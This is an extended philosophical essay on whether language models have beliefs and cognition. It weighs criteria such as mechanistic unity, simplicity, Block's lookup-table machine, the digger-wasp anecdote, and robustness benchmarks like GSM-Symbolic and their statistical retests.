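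For a language model, we have to choose a class of behaviour, such as what a chatbot does while helping someone repair a faulty program. It might respond to an error message, a complaint in French or an implausible number in the output, and it might rewrite a line, ask to see another file or recommend an update. We can group these episodes by saying that the chatbot does what it thinks will get the program working. Describing the matrix multiplication does not pick out this class, because the model multiplies the same matrices when it writes a sonnet.

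A deflationist could answer that the trained network is one mathematical function from texts to probabilities, which looks like a single generalisation. But Bennett's single mechanisms link a few quantities in the input to a few in the output, while this function has billions of weights and may take thousands of tokens at once, so it is more like a whole nervous system than a thermostat's strip. A deflationist could also answer that every output is a token. But Bennett requires variety only in the input, and a typist's outputs are all keystrokes too.

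A better deflationist reply is that the variety may be an illusion. Inputs that seem varied to us may still form one sensory kind, because that depends on how the system registers them. Bennett's example is an animal that seems to recognise fear in others by many signs but is really detecting a single smell. The image classifier that identified horses by a watermark is a real case. When an animal responds to sights, smells and sounds, we have good reason to doubt that a single mechanism is responsible. A chatbot receives everything as text, so the apparent variety of its clues is weaker evidence against a single mechanism, and experimenters have to look for a hidden common cue.

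Researchers sometimes find something similar inside a network. If a model completes "Marisol" with "Ferreira", someone might say that it remembers the character and wants to get her surname right. To the extent that an induction head is responsible, a single generalisation about repeated tokens covers all such completions, and by Bennett's standard that remark is false. But this standard can debunk one attribution to a language model without debunking the others, so the deflationist has to look for such mechanisms one attribution at a time.

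Bennett offers the condition as necessary but not sufficient, so a system that meets it may still lack thoughts and wants. He adds that the system must not have acquired its many mechanisms by coincidence, because if it had, seeing some of them at work would give us no reason to expect others. Evolution, a designer or an ability to learn could each rule out coincidence. Training plausibly does so for language models, even though their weights usually stay fixed afterwards. Bennett allows that animals unable to learn could still have goals if their origin explained why all their mechanisms served the same end.

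Block's conversation machine shows why a further requirement is needed. No simple link between stimulus and response covers its witty replies, because its table has so many entries for such varied inputs, and its designers put those entries there on purpose. Bennett tentatively suggests that in a real thinker, the inner routes that serve a common goal would be more likely to overlap. A lookup table's entries don't overlap in this way, whereas a language model uses many of the same weights for all its replies.

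### Does the reply to the strong version protect the thermostat?

Cappelen and Dever also object to the claim that text prediction fully explains what a language model does. They argue that if "what it does" includes understanding questions, answering them and changing its mind, the sceptic has conceded that the model has these capacities and is merely explaining them. Excluding these capacities would beg the question, because it assumes from the start that the model lacks them.

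The same reply works just as well for McCarthy's thermostat. If an engineer says that the strip and the contact fully explain what the thermostat does, McCarthy's defender can ask whether that includes believing that the room is too cold. An engineer who says yes has conceded the belief, and one who says no has begged the question. The reply would even protect someone who thought that a falling rock wants to reach the ground, so it can't be what distinguishes a language model from a rock.

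The sceptic can avoid this dilemma, without assuming that mental states are absent, by describing what needs explaining in terms that both sides accept. For example, the switch closes at 66°F, the rock falls at a certain rate, and the model prints "Paris" after a question about the capital of France. If mental states were introduced to explain facts like these, and something else explains them better, the original reason for believing in the mental states is gone.

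Cappelen and Dever would probably not accept that starting point. They treat the claim that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France as an observation, not a theory about the output. But people also say they can see the thermostat sensing the cold, and Searle was surely right that this way of talking settles very little. An inflationist who relies on such observations has to explain why the one about ChatGPT is good evidence when the one about the thermostat is not.

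Their more practical objection, that nobody has given the complete explanation, does distinguish a large language model from a thermostat. An engineer can write down what a thermostat will do at every temperature, but no one can work out from the principle of text prediction what a large language model will do with every input. This difference might shrink as researchers learn more, though, so it can't be the reason a chatbot would have beliefs and a thermostat wouldn't.

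### What inflationists owe

Inflationists who agree with McCarthy that a thermostat has three beliefs need no further argument here. Those who call the thermostat non-cognitive need a reason, and several of their usual replies to deflationists undermine the obvious ones. They cannot say that a thermostat is just a strip of metal, because they reject that form of argument for chatbots. They also cannot say that physical and mental explanations never compete, because then a physical account of the strip would not count against the thermostat having beliefs.

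Shevlin considers a version of this problem for chess computers, whose moves we can predict by supposing they want to win. He replies that their "beliefs" are confined to the game, whereas a language model's belief-like states cover almost everything people can put into words and can combine to produce new conclusions. This difference is real, and even clearer for thermostats, but it doesn't yet explain why a narrow belief wouldn't be a belief.

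The thermostat's limits give inflationists part of a reason, since its construction leaves it with no way to remember yesterday, compare two plans or infer one fact from another. The same argument does not exclude McCarthy's three beliefs, which are so modest that a device needs only three states to have one for each belief. To exclude those as well, an inflationist needs something like Bennett's condition, on which a mechanistic explanation displaces an explanation by beliefs if a single mechanism covers exactly the behaviour that the beliefs would explain.

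If inflationists accepted that condition, they would have to defend attributing beliefs and goals to a language model one class of behaviour at a time, and give up any attribution that turned out to depend on a single cue or circuit. They would also need a way of counting mechanisms. ELIZA, for example, searched the user's sentence for keywords and put parts of it into stock replies, so a mention of a mother might lead to a question about the family. Someone could call this a single mechanism with different settings, but someone else could count several dozen mechanisms that all kept the conversation going, because each keyword had its own rules.

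## Simplicity as the criterion

The criterion that a system is non-cognitive if it is simple enough is ambiguous, because "simple" can describe a system's parts, its organisation, the objective that shaped it, or the explanation of what it does. A system can be simple in one of these ways without being simple in the others. The criterion seems easy to apply to rocks, thermostats and people. Many people would also apply it to ELIZA, which Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes as two hundred lines of BASIC and totally without intelligence. They would connect its lack of intelligence with its short length.

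### What may be simple

A transistor switches a current on or off, and a unit in a neural network does a little arithmetic. A nerve cell is far more complicated than either, but its atoms are no more complicated than those in a thermostat. Everything has simple parts at a low enough level, so having simple parts cannot make a system non-cognitive.

One way to measure the organisation of a whole system is its description length, the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. Mathematicians define this for strings of symbols and call it Kolmogorov complexity. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, gives the usual formula:

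K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

K(x) is the length |p| of the shortest program p that makes a general-purpose computer U print the string x. A million repetitions of "01" have a short description because a one-line program prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Choosing a different computer changes K by at most a fixed amount, which is the same for every string. No program can calculate K for every string, so in practice people usually work with upper bounds. To apply the measure to a machine, we can write out its design as a string.

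A system's objective is whatever training, evolution or a designer selected it for, such as next-token prediction. Its behaviour has a simple explanation if a short account covers everything it does, as with a thermostat.

| System | Parts | Organisation | Objective | Explanation of its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Simple | Simple, if we ignore the exact positions of its atoms | None | Simple |
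| Thermostat | Simple | Simple | Simple | Simple |
| Lookup table for conversation | Simple | A vast store with a simple search | Reply sensibly to anything | Simple: it returns the stored reply |
| Digger wasp | Complex cells | Complex | Leave descendants | Disputed |
| Language model | Simple | Complex | Predict the next token, at first | Nobody has a complete one |
| Human | Complex cells | Complex | Leave descendants | Nobody has a complete one |

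People differ from thermostats most clearly in how they are organised and how hard their behaviour is to explain, and a language model is closer to a person in both respects. A language model's first training objective is simple, but so is the one that shaped us. Someone who argues that thermostats are too simple to think, and that language models are simple too, is probably using "simple" in two different senses.

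### Block's conversation machine

Block's machine has an enormous store and an almost trivial way of using it. He begins with all the strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour. There are finitely many of these, because English has finitely many words. A large team of programmers picks out the strings in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before, and records them on tape. The machine then works like this:

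1. The user types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The user types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

The machine continues in this way until the hour is up. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might record what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. In another version, they arrange the conversations as a branching tree with one reply at each point, so the machine never has to select between replies.

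The machine has a sensible reply to anything anyone types, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". According to Millière and Buckner, philosophers generally agree with him.

Nobody could build Block's machine, which would have to store every sensible hour-long conversation. Block takes an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, guesses that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking the conceptual claim that being able to converse sensibly is enough for intelligence.

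It might seem that such a machine must at least have a very long description. But suppose, as Block allows, that the programmers decide what Aunt Bertha would say by applying a psychological theory of her. A short program could then print the whole table by running that theory on every possible conversation in turn:

K(table) ≤ K(theory of Aunt Bertha) + a small amount

Measured by description length, the table is hardly more complex than a program that works out Aunt Bertha's replies as it goes along, because describing the table takes only a few extra instructions for listing the conversations. Description length therefore measures the regularity in the replies but doesn't show whether the machine uses it.

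Choi avoids this problem by counting everything the machine actually stores. He defines the intelligence density of a system S as

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

where N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and C is the total length of its program and data. Two outputs are independent if knowing one is no help in describing the other. In Choi's example, a table covers every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It has 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ entries of roughly 1,300 bits each, so its density is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. A procedure for long multiplication stays the same length however long the numbers are, so its density grows without limit, and Choi says that a system of this kind *knows* its domain. An adding circuit is in between. It needs more components to handle longer numbers, so its density stays roughly constant, and Choi classes it as computing without knowing.

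This classifies Block's machine the way most people want, but it would be an awkward standard for non-cognition. A few lines of code for long multiplication would count as knowing multiplication, which many people who call calculators non-cognitive would deny. The definition also seems to cover a program that merely repeats whatever anyone types, since that program is very short and has no limit on its independent outputs. Choi could accept both results because he is measuring intelligence on a scale that begins with single logic gates, but someone who wants a reason to exclude calculators could not.

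Block's main complaint is that the machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers, and he does not rely on simplicity. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares this to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but his games are no evidence that he is clever. Block denies that this reasoning applies to every machine people design, because a machine with its own ways of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence.

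Block also describes a machine with no stored replies. It calculates the paths of all the elementary particles in your body and uses them to control a robot that behaves exactly as you would. He is inclined to say that this machine is not intelligent either, although its calculations would be far from simple. This opinion is less persuasive, because a simulation that detailed would include everything that happens in your brain while you think. But if he is right, simplicity cannot be the reason that neither machine is intelligent. He says that the conversation machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence needs, and admits that he can't say much about what richness is.

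Systems other than lookup tables also apply a simple operation to a large store. The code that runs a trained language model can be a few hundred lines long, with nearly everything distinctive about the model in its weights. Similarly, an ordinary computer's processor repeats a small set of operations, and the program in memory determines what they achieve. Block's machine differs from both because its entries don't overlap.

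### The arithmetic of storage

Language models would be machines of Block's type if they stored a continuation for every text they might receive, but there are far too many texts. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives the number of possible sequences of 20 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, as

50,000²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³

or roughly 10⁹⁴. A model with 10¹² parameters would have to fit about 10⁸² of these sequences into each parameter. Twenty tokens make only a sentence or so, and chatbots can take in many thousands. *Parrot Mind* (2023) makes the same point with smaller numbers. With 10,000 tokens and sequences of only five, there are 10²⁰ contexts, compared with about 10¹¹ parameters in GPT-3 and about as many tokens in its training text. *Parrot Mind* infers that language must have a structure that greatly reduces what a model has to learn.

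Most of the 10⁹⁴ sequences are gibberish, and a table could leave them out. Even so, Block's guess of 10¹⁵ sensible sentences, which he calls utterly arbitrary, is a thousand times the number of parameters. A model of this size therefore cannot have a separate entry for every context it can handle, and must produce at least some of its output by using the same weights for many different contexts.

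A system can produce answers without storing them all and still be non-cognitive. An eight-digit calculator can add about 10¹⁶ different pairs of numbers, so it can't be storing all the sums, yet it is one of the agreed examples of a non-cognitive system. The argument about storage also applies to people. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) points out that nobody could pass the Turing test in practice by brute force with a lookup table, and concludes that the mind is not a lookup table, since people can pass the test.

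Partial memorisation remains possible. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tests models of different sizes on sequences from their training text. A model with 125 million parameters had memorised 4,812 of the sequences, and one with 6 billion had memorised 14,792, including 10,273 that the smaller model had not. A deflationist can therefore say that a particular impressive answer was memorised, and the figure of 10⁹⁴ contexts does not rebut that claim. A model might also use a lookup table that accepts approximate matches. In an example from *Representation in large language models* (2025), a translation program that has stored "cat" and "kitten" meets the new word "kitty", finds that it shares more pairs of letters with "kitten" than with "cat", and returns the French for "kitten". It is a further question whether such a program represents anything.

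It is also unclear that retrieval would be non-cognitive. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes someone who knows a single-digit product by heart as using a lookup table. If she had also memorised all the two- and three-digit products, she could look those up instead of working them out. She would then be remembering, which is a standard example of cognition. Hussain and colleagues add that people often rely on memorisation in tasks that are supposed to test reasoning. A deflationist can answer that this person learned the products herself, while someone else filled in Block's table, but that answer depends on history rather than simplicity.

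### Simple objectives

Hussain and colleagues use a facetious comparison to answer the claim that nothing trained merely to predict the next token could have cognition. Evolution selected our ancestors for how many descendants they left, so by the same reasoning people are "just next-child producers". But people do have cognition, so a simple objective doesn't always produce a simple system.

Hussain and colleagues concede that human evolution and the training of a language model differ in important ways. The environment in which people evolved was potentially richer than a collection of online text. Our ancestors also had complex nervous systems and competed for resources. These conditions may have favoured intermediate goals, such as finding food or keeping allies, that led to cognition more readily than next-token prediction would. But they argue that a network might still acquire useful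 intermediate goals by modelling those of the people who wrote its training text.

This is a plausible account of what training might produce. Hussain and colleagues leave open how far next-token prediction enables or prevents cognition. The comparison with evolution refutes the general rule that simple objectives produce simple systems, but it cannot show that language models are an exception, because evolution's single objective has produced grass as well as people.

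Next-token prediction has also produced very different systems. Suppose a program counts how often each token follows each other token in a large body of text, and always predicts the most frequent successor. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it needs a table of 50,000² = 2.5 billion entries, which an ordinary computer can store. The program has the same objective as a language model in the first stage of training, but it is literally a lookup table and uses only the last token to make each prediction.

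Grunewald (2023), in *Against LLM Reductionism*, imagines selecting chimpanzees for the same task. A hundred thousand of them grow up in isolation, then guess the next word in texts from the internet. The best 1% become the parents of the next generation, and this continues for a trillion years. At first, the successful chimpanzees might just choose "the" a lot. Grunewald speculates that their descendants would end up with something like knowledge of syntax, mathematics and the people who wrote the texts, because all of these help with prediction. He admits to assuming that mutations could supply such knowledge. A deflationist could object that chimpanzees can perceive and remember before the selection begins, so the story doesn't show that prediction could create cognition where there was none. The comparison with evolution is better in this respect, since evolution began with things that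 had no cognition.

The brain may also have a simple objective. Hussain and colleagues mention several theories on which it works largely by predicting its sensory input. These theories are controversial, but anyone who accepts one can't also hold that a predictive objective rules out cognition.

### Morgan's canon

Psychologists who study animals have long had a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that seems to favour simple explanations. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed it in 1894. It forbids explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Morgan's terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched the dog hit on the movement by accident and gradually get better at it, so he put the skill down to trial and error rather than an understanding of latches.

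Morgan did not base the rule on simplicity. He observed that an explanation in terms of higher faculties may well be simpler, and that a simple explanation is not always true. For example, "Tony understands latches" is shorter than the history of Tony's attempts. The rule also does not separate cognitive from non-cognitive systems, because the lower faculties in Morgan's scheme are mental too.

The horse Clever Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, illustrates the same limitation. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) recount in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that his owner was unconsciously giving him cues to the answer. This removed the reason for thinking that Hans could calculate, but it did not make him non-cognitive, because he still had to see very slight movements and learn what they meant. Favouring the lower explanation can also lead to mistakes. Early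 studies concluded that dogs could not track hidden objects, because they failed a test in which an experimenter moves a reward inside a container and hides it somewhere else. Voudouris and colleagues report that the dogs were following the container, and that other tests suggest they can track hidden objects.

Millière and Buckner propose a version of Morgan's canon for language models. Researchers would begin with the hypothesis that a model retrieves its answers from memory, as Block's machine does, and then look for evidence against it. This is a sensible way to design experiments, but failing to refute the hypothesis would not establish it, and evidence against it would rule out only one of many undemanding explanations.

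### Is association too simple?

In modern animal psychology, the lower explanation is usually association. An animal learns to link one event with another, or an action with its result, by experiencing them together. Buckner (2011) describes a standard method in which researchers accept a cognitive explanation only after ruling out "mere association". He argues that this method faces a problem because some recent models of learning meet the proposed criteria for both cognition and association.

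The best-known model of associative learning, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, shows why. Suppose a rat hears a noise before each of a series of electric shocks. In a slightly simplified form, the model gives the change in the strength V of a signal's link with the shock on each trial:

ΔV = k(λ − ΣV)

Here k is a learning rate, λ is the greatest strength the shock can support, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the signals present. If k is 0.2 and λ is 1, the strength of the noise's link rises from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.36, then to 0.488, and eventually approaches 1. The term in brackets is the difference between what happened and what the signals led the rat to expect, so the rat learns most when the shock is a surprise.

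The model accounts for an experiment by the psychologist Leon Kamin in which rats first learned that a noise predicted a shock, and then received the noise and a light together before the same shock. They learned very little about the light, although it had come before the shock many times. In the equation, the noise had already brought ΣV close to λ, so there was almost nothing left to learn. If associative learning works this way, it involves a memory, a prediction and a correction, and it is hard to see why that would be the opposite of cognition.

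On the other hand, a spreadsheet can apply the same equation. Anyone who counts associative learning as cognition because it follows this equation seems to have to say that the spreadsheet also learns and predicts. Some inflationists might accept this, but others would need to identify something besides the equation that the rat has and the spreadsheet lacks.

Cecilia Heyes and Mike Dacey give different reasons for not treating association as a lesser alternative to cognition. Heyes argued in 2012 that neither simplicity nor evolutionary theory justifies automatically preferring associative explanations. She recommends spelling out the rival explanations until they make different predictions, and then testing them. Dacey argued in 2016 that association is not a particular kind of process. On his view, calling two thoughts associated means that one tends to lead to the other, without specifying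 how. An associative description could therefore be true of a process of any complexity, so it cannot show that the process is too simple to be cognitive.

### Worms, vehicles and weather

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a difficult case for the claim that simplicity is enough to make a system non-cognitive. Its most common sex has only 302 nerve cells, whose connections biologists have mapped. The worm backs away when someone taps its dish, but it responds less after many taps, and with suitable training this effect can last for a day. In 2005, Yun Zhang, Hang Lu and Cornelia Bargmann reported that worms exposed to harmful bacteria learned to avoid the bacteria's smell.

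Voudouris and colleagues note that most accounts of cognition include learning, memory and decision-making, and that researchers now apply cognitive terms even to bacteria and slime moulds, which have no nerve cells. Anyone who accepts these uses will say that the worm has a little cognition. Those who think researchers are using the terms too loosely will disagree, but they need a reason other than the worm's size, because the dispute is about whether something that small can have cognition.

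The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg supplied examples on the deflationist's side in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of imaginary toy machines. One has a light sensor and a wheel on each side, with the wires crossed:

left wheel speed = k × light at the right sensor

right wheel speed = k × light at the left sensor

A lamp on the left gives the left sensor more light, which makes the right wheel turn faster. The vehicle therefore swings towards the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer. An observer might think that it hates the lamp and wants to destroy it. If the wires run straight instead of crossing, the vehicle turns away, as if afraid. Braitenberg concluded that inventing such a machine is much easier than working out its structure from its behaviour, and that observers tend to assume there is more inside than there is.

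Most people stop attributing hatred to the vehicle once they know how it is wired. The vehicle's simplicity may explain this, but Bennett's unity condition explains it at least as well. Two equations account for everything the vehicle does, so attributing a desire to destroy lamps would add nothing to the explanation. The condition also distinguishes the worm from the vehicle if the worm avoids the bacteria in several ways that no single mechanism accounts for. Counting parts would only place both near the bottom of the scale.

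Weather is very complex, yet almost everyone regards it as non-cognitive. A hurricane draws heat from the sea, keeps its form for days and responds to the conditions around it, and forecasters need supercomputers to predict its path. Even a litre of still air has an enormous description length if we include the position and speed of each of its roughly 10²² molecules. These examples refute the idea that complexity is enough for cognition, so an inflationist gains little by pointing out that a language model has a trillion parameters. They are compatible with the simplicity criterion, which allows for non-cognitive systems that are not simple.

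### Setting a threshold

A usable criterion needs a threshold below which a system is too simple to count as cognitive. Counting parts ranks systems in the wrong order, with a calculator chip above a worm. The Intel 4004, a chip designed for a desktop calculator and sold from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, several times the number of nerve cells in the worm *C. elegans*. A threshold high enough to exclude the calculator would therefore also exclude the worm.

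Description length is a better measure of organisation, but it depends on what we choose to describe. Choi accepts this, and points out that a brain described by its synapses is a different computational system from the same brain described by its molecules. The human genome contains about 6 × 10⁹ bits, while an adult brain has at least 10¹⁴ connections between nerve cells. A language model with 10¹² parameters is therefore more complex than a person if we measure the genome, and less complex if we count the connections. Even if both sides agreed on a measure, the cases they agree on, that calculators are not cognitive and people are, would only place the threshold somewhere between the two. Choosing a point in that range would also mean choosing which systems within it count as cognitive.

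Another possible criterion is how fast a system has to grow as its task gets longer. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) supposes that two people never need to exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one of them decides that the other is conscious. A table of all such conversations would be finite, but its size would grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Perhaps a system is non-cognitive if it can handle longer tasks only by growing exponentially. Both sides can check this without first deciding whether language models think. One reason to adopt the criterion is that such a system gains nothing from what different cases have in common.

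Block considered a similar proposal and found it ambiguous. If intelligence requires avoiding exponential growth altogether, people may not be intelligent, because our own methods may only postpone it long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, a compressed version of his machine might count as intelligent. The proposal also gives no reason for calling thermostats and calculators non-cognitive.

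A lower threshold follows from what particular capacities require. To remember reliably which of eight doors it came through, a system needs at least eight possible states, or log₂ 8 = 3 bits of memory. This kind of argument doesn't assume any position on machine cognition, but it rules out only one capacity at a time, and the requirements are very small. Even a basic calculator can store far more than three bits.

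## Inflexibility as the criterion

On another criterion, a system is non-cognitive if it is inflexible. On a cold day, a thermostat keeps the heating on while the warmth escapes through open windows, whereas a person who wanted a warm room would notice the draught and close them. The connection between inflexibility and non-cognition is plausible because perceiving and reasoning help an animal to change what it does when its circumstances change, so behaviour that never changes gives no sign of either.

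"Inflexible" can mean at least four things:

1. The system always gives the same response to the same input.
2. It does not learn, so nothing that happens to it improves how it responds later.
3. It fails when someone changes the conditions slightly.
4. It cannot take on a new kind of task.

Always giving the same response is the least useful of these. If it means that output = f(input) for some fixed rule f, an ordinary thermostat is not inflexible, because at 20 degrees its heating may be on or off. If the rule also includes the system's inner state, so that output = f(input, state), every deterministic machine is inflexible, and so are people if physical laws determine what their brains do next. Most chatbots can answer the same question in different ways because they choose among likely tokens partly at random, but nobody would think a thermostat closer to cognition if its maker added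 a random element.

### The digger wasp

Philosophers usually illustrate inflexible behaviour with a female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*, which the engineer Dean Wooldridge described in *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963). The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again without it. According to Wooldridge, this once happened forty times in a row, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. He thought the routine would remind computer scientists of subroutines stored in a machine.

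*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces how the anecdote spread. Douglas Hofstadter quoted it in his *Scientific American* column in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent. Dennett used the story for thirty years, and in *Elbow Room* (1984) he discussed the fear that people are sphexish too, only less obviously. If people could be sphexish to some extent, being sphexish can't be enough to make something non-cognitive.

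The experiment comes from the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported it in 1879. He moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and the other wasps he tested in that colony were just as persistent. But in a second colony of the same species, the wasps took the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in after two or three repetitions. The next day, at a third site, the wasps repeated the routine every time. Keijzer found the story in a 1931 book from Wooldridge's references. Wooldridge left out an American wasp described in the same paragraph of that book. George and Elizabeth Peckham had tested her on several days, and she broke off the routine after four to seven repetitions.

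Jane Brockmann published the most systematic version of the test in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen positions around the burrow, between 2 and 8 centimetres from the entrance. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the loop by pulling the prey in, and five gave up looking for it. The other four did not finish, for various reasons. When Brockmann retested fourteen wasps, four stayed in the loop and five broke out of it.

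The repeated visit may also be useful. Brockmann thought it almost certainly adaptive, because prey can get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner, who studied related wasps in the 1950s, noticed that some of them use the visit to turn round, so that they come out head first and can seize the prey. He also watched a wasp whose caterpillar kept sliding down a steep slope. She failed six times to turn and grab it quickly enough. On the seventh attempt she gripped it in the middle, dragged it above the entrance and held it there with her legs while she turned.

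Other experiments give direct evidence of memory. In the 1930s the Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends and his wife studied a wasp species that looks after several nests at once. They replaced a nest with a plaster copy so they could add or remove caterpillars. The wasp inspected the nest once, without bringing food, and then adjusted how much she brought for the rest of that day and even the next. On most accounts, keeping track of several nests in this way counts as memory.

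Keijzer concludes that the results were mixed from the start, and that no biologist who has studied the question would call the wasp's behaviour either completely fixed or completely variable. He does not claim that wasps are as flexible as the Peckhams believed. In 2007 the philosophers Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels, who had used the wasp to illustrate non-cognitive processing, acknowledged the doubts in a note but wrote that the general idea was clear enough without the example. Even if it is, anyone who relies on the wasp as a paradigm case needs to get the facts about it right.

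Even if every wasp had behaved as Wooldridge described, his account would cover only one routine. A wasp that can't stop inspecting her burrow still has to find prey, sting it in the right place and fly home, and rigidity in one process doesn't show that all the others are non-cognitive.

### The robustness argument

Critics of language models also argue from failures in slightly altered situations. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the robustness strategy. They compare it to the reasoning of a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor begins to suspect that the student cheated, or memorised the answers to questions that the tutor had used before. For a model M and a cognitive capacity C, the argument goes like this:

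1. If M has C, then M should perform robustly on any type of task for which C is enough.
2. M fails on some task of that type.
3. So we should be less confident that M has C, because C is no longer the best explanation of M's successes.

The conclusion only lowers our confidence that the system has one particular capacity. The system may still have others, just as a student who can't do arithmetic can still read the questions.

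The effect of a failure on our confidence depends on how likely the failure would be in each case:

odds of C after the failure = odds of C before it × P(failure | C) / P(failure | no C)

Suppose that students who understand arithmetic fail a certain test 5% of the time, and students who don't understand it fail 80% of the time. A failure then divides the odds that a student understands arithmetic by 16. But if the test is in tiny print and both groups fail 80% of the time, a failure doesn't change the odds. Much of the disagreement about language models is over which of these cases their failures resemble.

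Calculators are a problem for using this argument as a standard for non-cognition. A calculator still adds correctly when the numbers in a sum are changed, as long as they fit on its display, and it does so more reliably than any person. If calculators are non-cognitive, the reason can't be that they fail on altered sums.

### Arithmetic problems with new names and numbers

The best-known experiment of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic*, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024. They began with GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that models may have seen in training because it is public. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new problems. The 25 models they tested did consistently worse on the new versions than on the originals, which the researchers took as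 a sign that the models did not genuinely reason.

In another experiment, they added an irrelevant clause to each problem. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Such clauses reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models on the versions with new names and numbers. Fifty versions of one problem are not fifty independent pieces of evidence, because a problem that is hard for a model will probably be hard in every version. They therefore used a statistical model that gives each problem its own level of difficulty:

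log-odds of a correct answer = a + bV + uₚ

Here V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, uₚ is how easy problem p is for the language model being tested, a is a constant, and b is the effect that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported. This effect was statistically significant in only 8 of the 20 models.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. They measured the size of the numbers in a problem by adding their logarithms, so a problem containing 10 and 1,000 scores 1 + 3 = 4. Once they allowed for this score, the effect was no longer significant in half of the eight models. Someone who sets up a problem correctly but then multiplies large numbers incorrectly has made an arithmetic mistake, which Długosz and colleagues argue we shouldn't call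 a failure of reasoning.

The eight models failed in several ways. One small model, phi-2, no longer did worse on the new versions when it could write a short program to do the calculation. Another, gemma-2b, no longer did worse when the examples in its instructions listed the known quantities and the goal under separate headings. For two others, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except reliance on patterns from the training data, which the sceptics had suspected of all eight.

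This is a fair correction, but it doesn't show that the other twelve models were robust. With only 100 original problems, the test could have missed a small effect. The retest also covered only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and it left out the irrelevant clauses, which had caused the largest drops in performance.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) helps fill that gap by applying seven kinds of alteration, each at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. Irrelevant context still had some effect, but only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed under it. The stronger models largely coped with changes of format and wording. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. Claude Haiku 4.5 was no more robust to new names and numbers when it could run and revise code than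 when it reasoned in words.

*GSM-Symbolic* was public before developers trained that model, so the altered problems may have been in its training data. As one remedy, *GSM-SEM* (2026) offers a program that keeps generating new variants in which the meaning changes but the final answer stays the same. Grzankowski and colleagues raise the more general difficulty that nobody has said how new a problem has to be. If only the names are different, a model might succeed because it has practically seen the problem before, but a very different problem may require abilities that the experimenters did not intend to test.

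### Competence and performance

A system can also fail a task despite having the capacity the task is meant to test. Linguists and psychologists describe this with Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. In *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define the terms without assuming that the system knows anything. *Performance* is how closely the system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and *competence* is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student may perform badly because of nerves despite having the competence, or perform well without it by cheating.

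Language models, for example, have often failed to say how many r's are in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit on perception. A person who had heard the word but never seen it written might also get the answer wrong, and we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't count to three.

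Millière and Rathkopf describe three sorts of interference with a language model's performance:

- *Extra demands of the task.* Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing a model's grammar. Asking it which of two sentences is better English often gave worse results than checking whether it assigned a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied". The question requires an ability to report on grammar as well as sensitivity to it.
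- *Too little computation.* A model produces each token after a fixed number of steps. In one experiment, models had to say whether any three numbers in a set added up to zero. They answered perfectly if they could first print a row of meaningless dots, which gave them more steps, but did no better than a baseline if they had to answer at once.
- *Competition inside the network.* A network that has learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic may still give wrong answers because memorised examples interfere with it.

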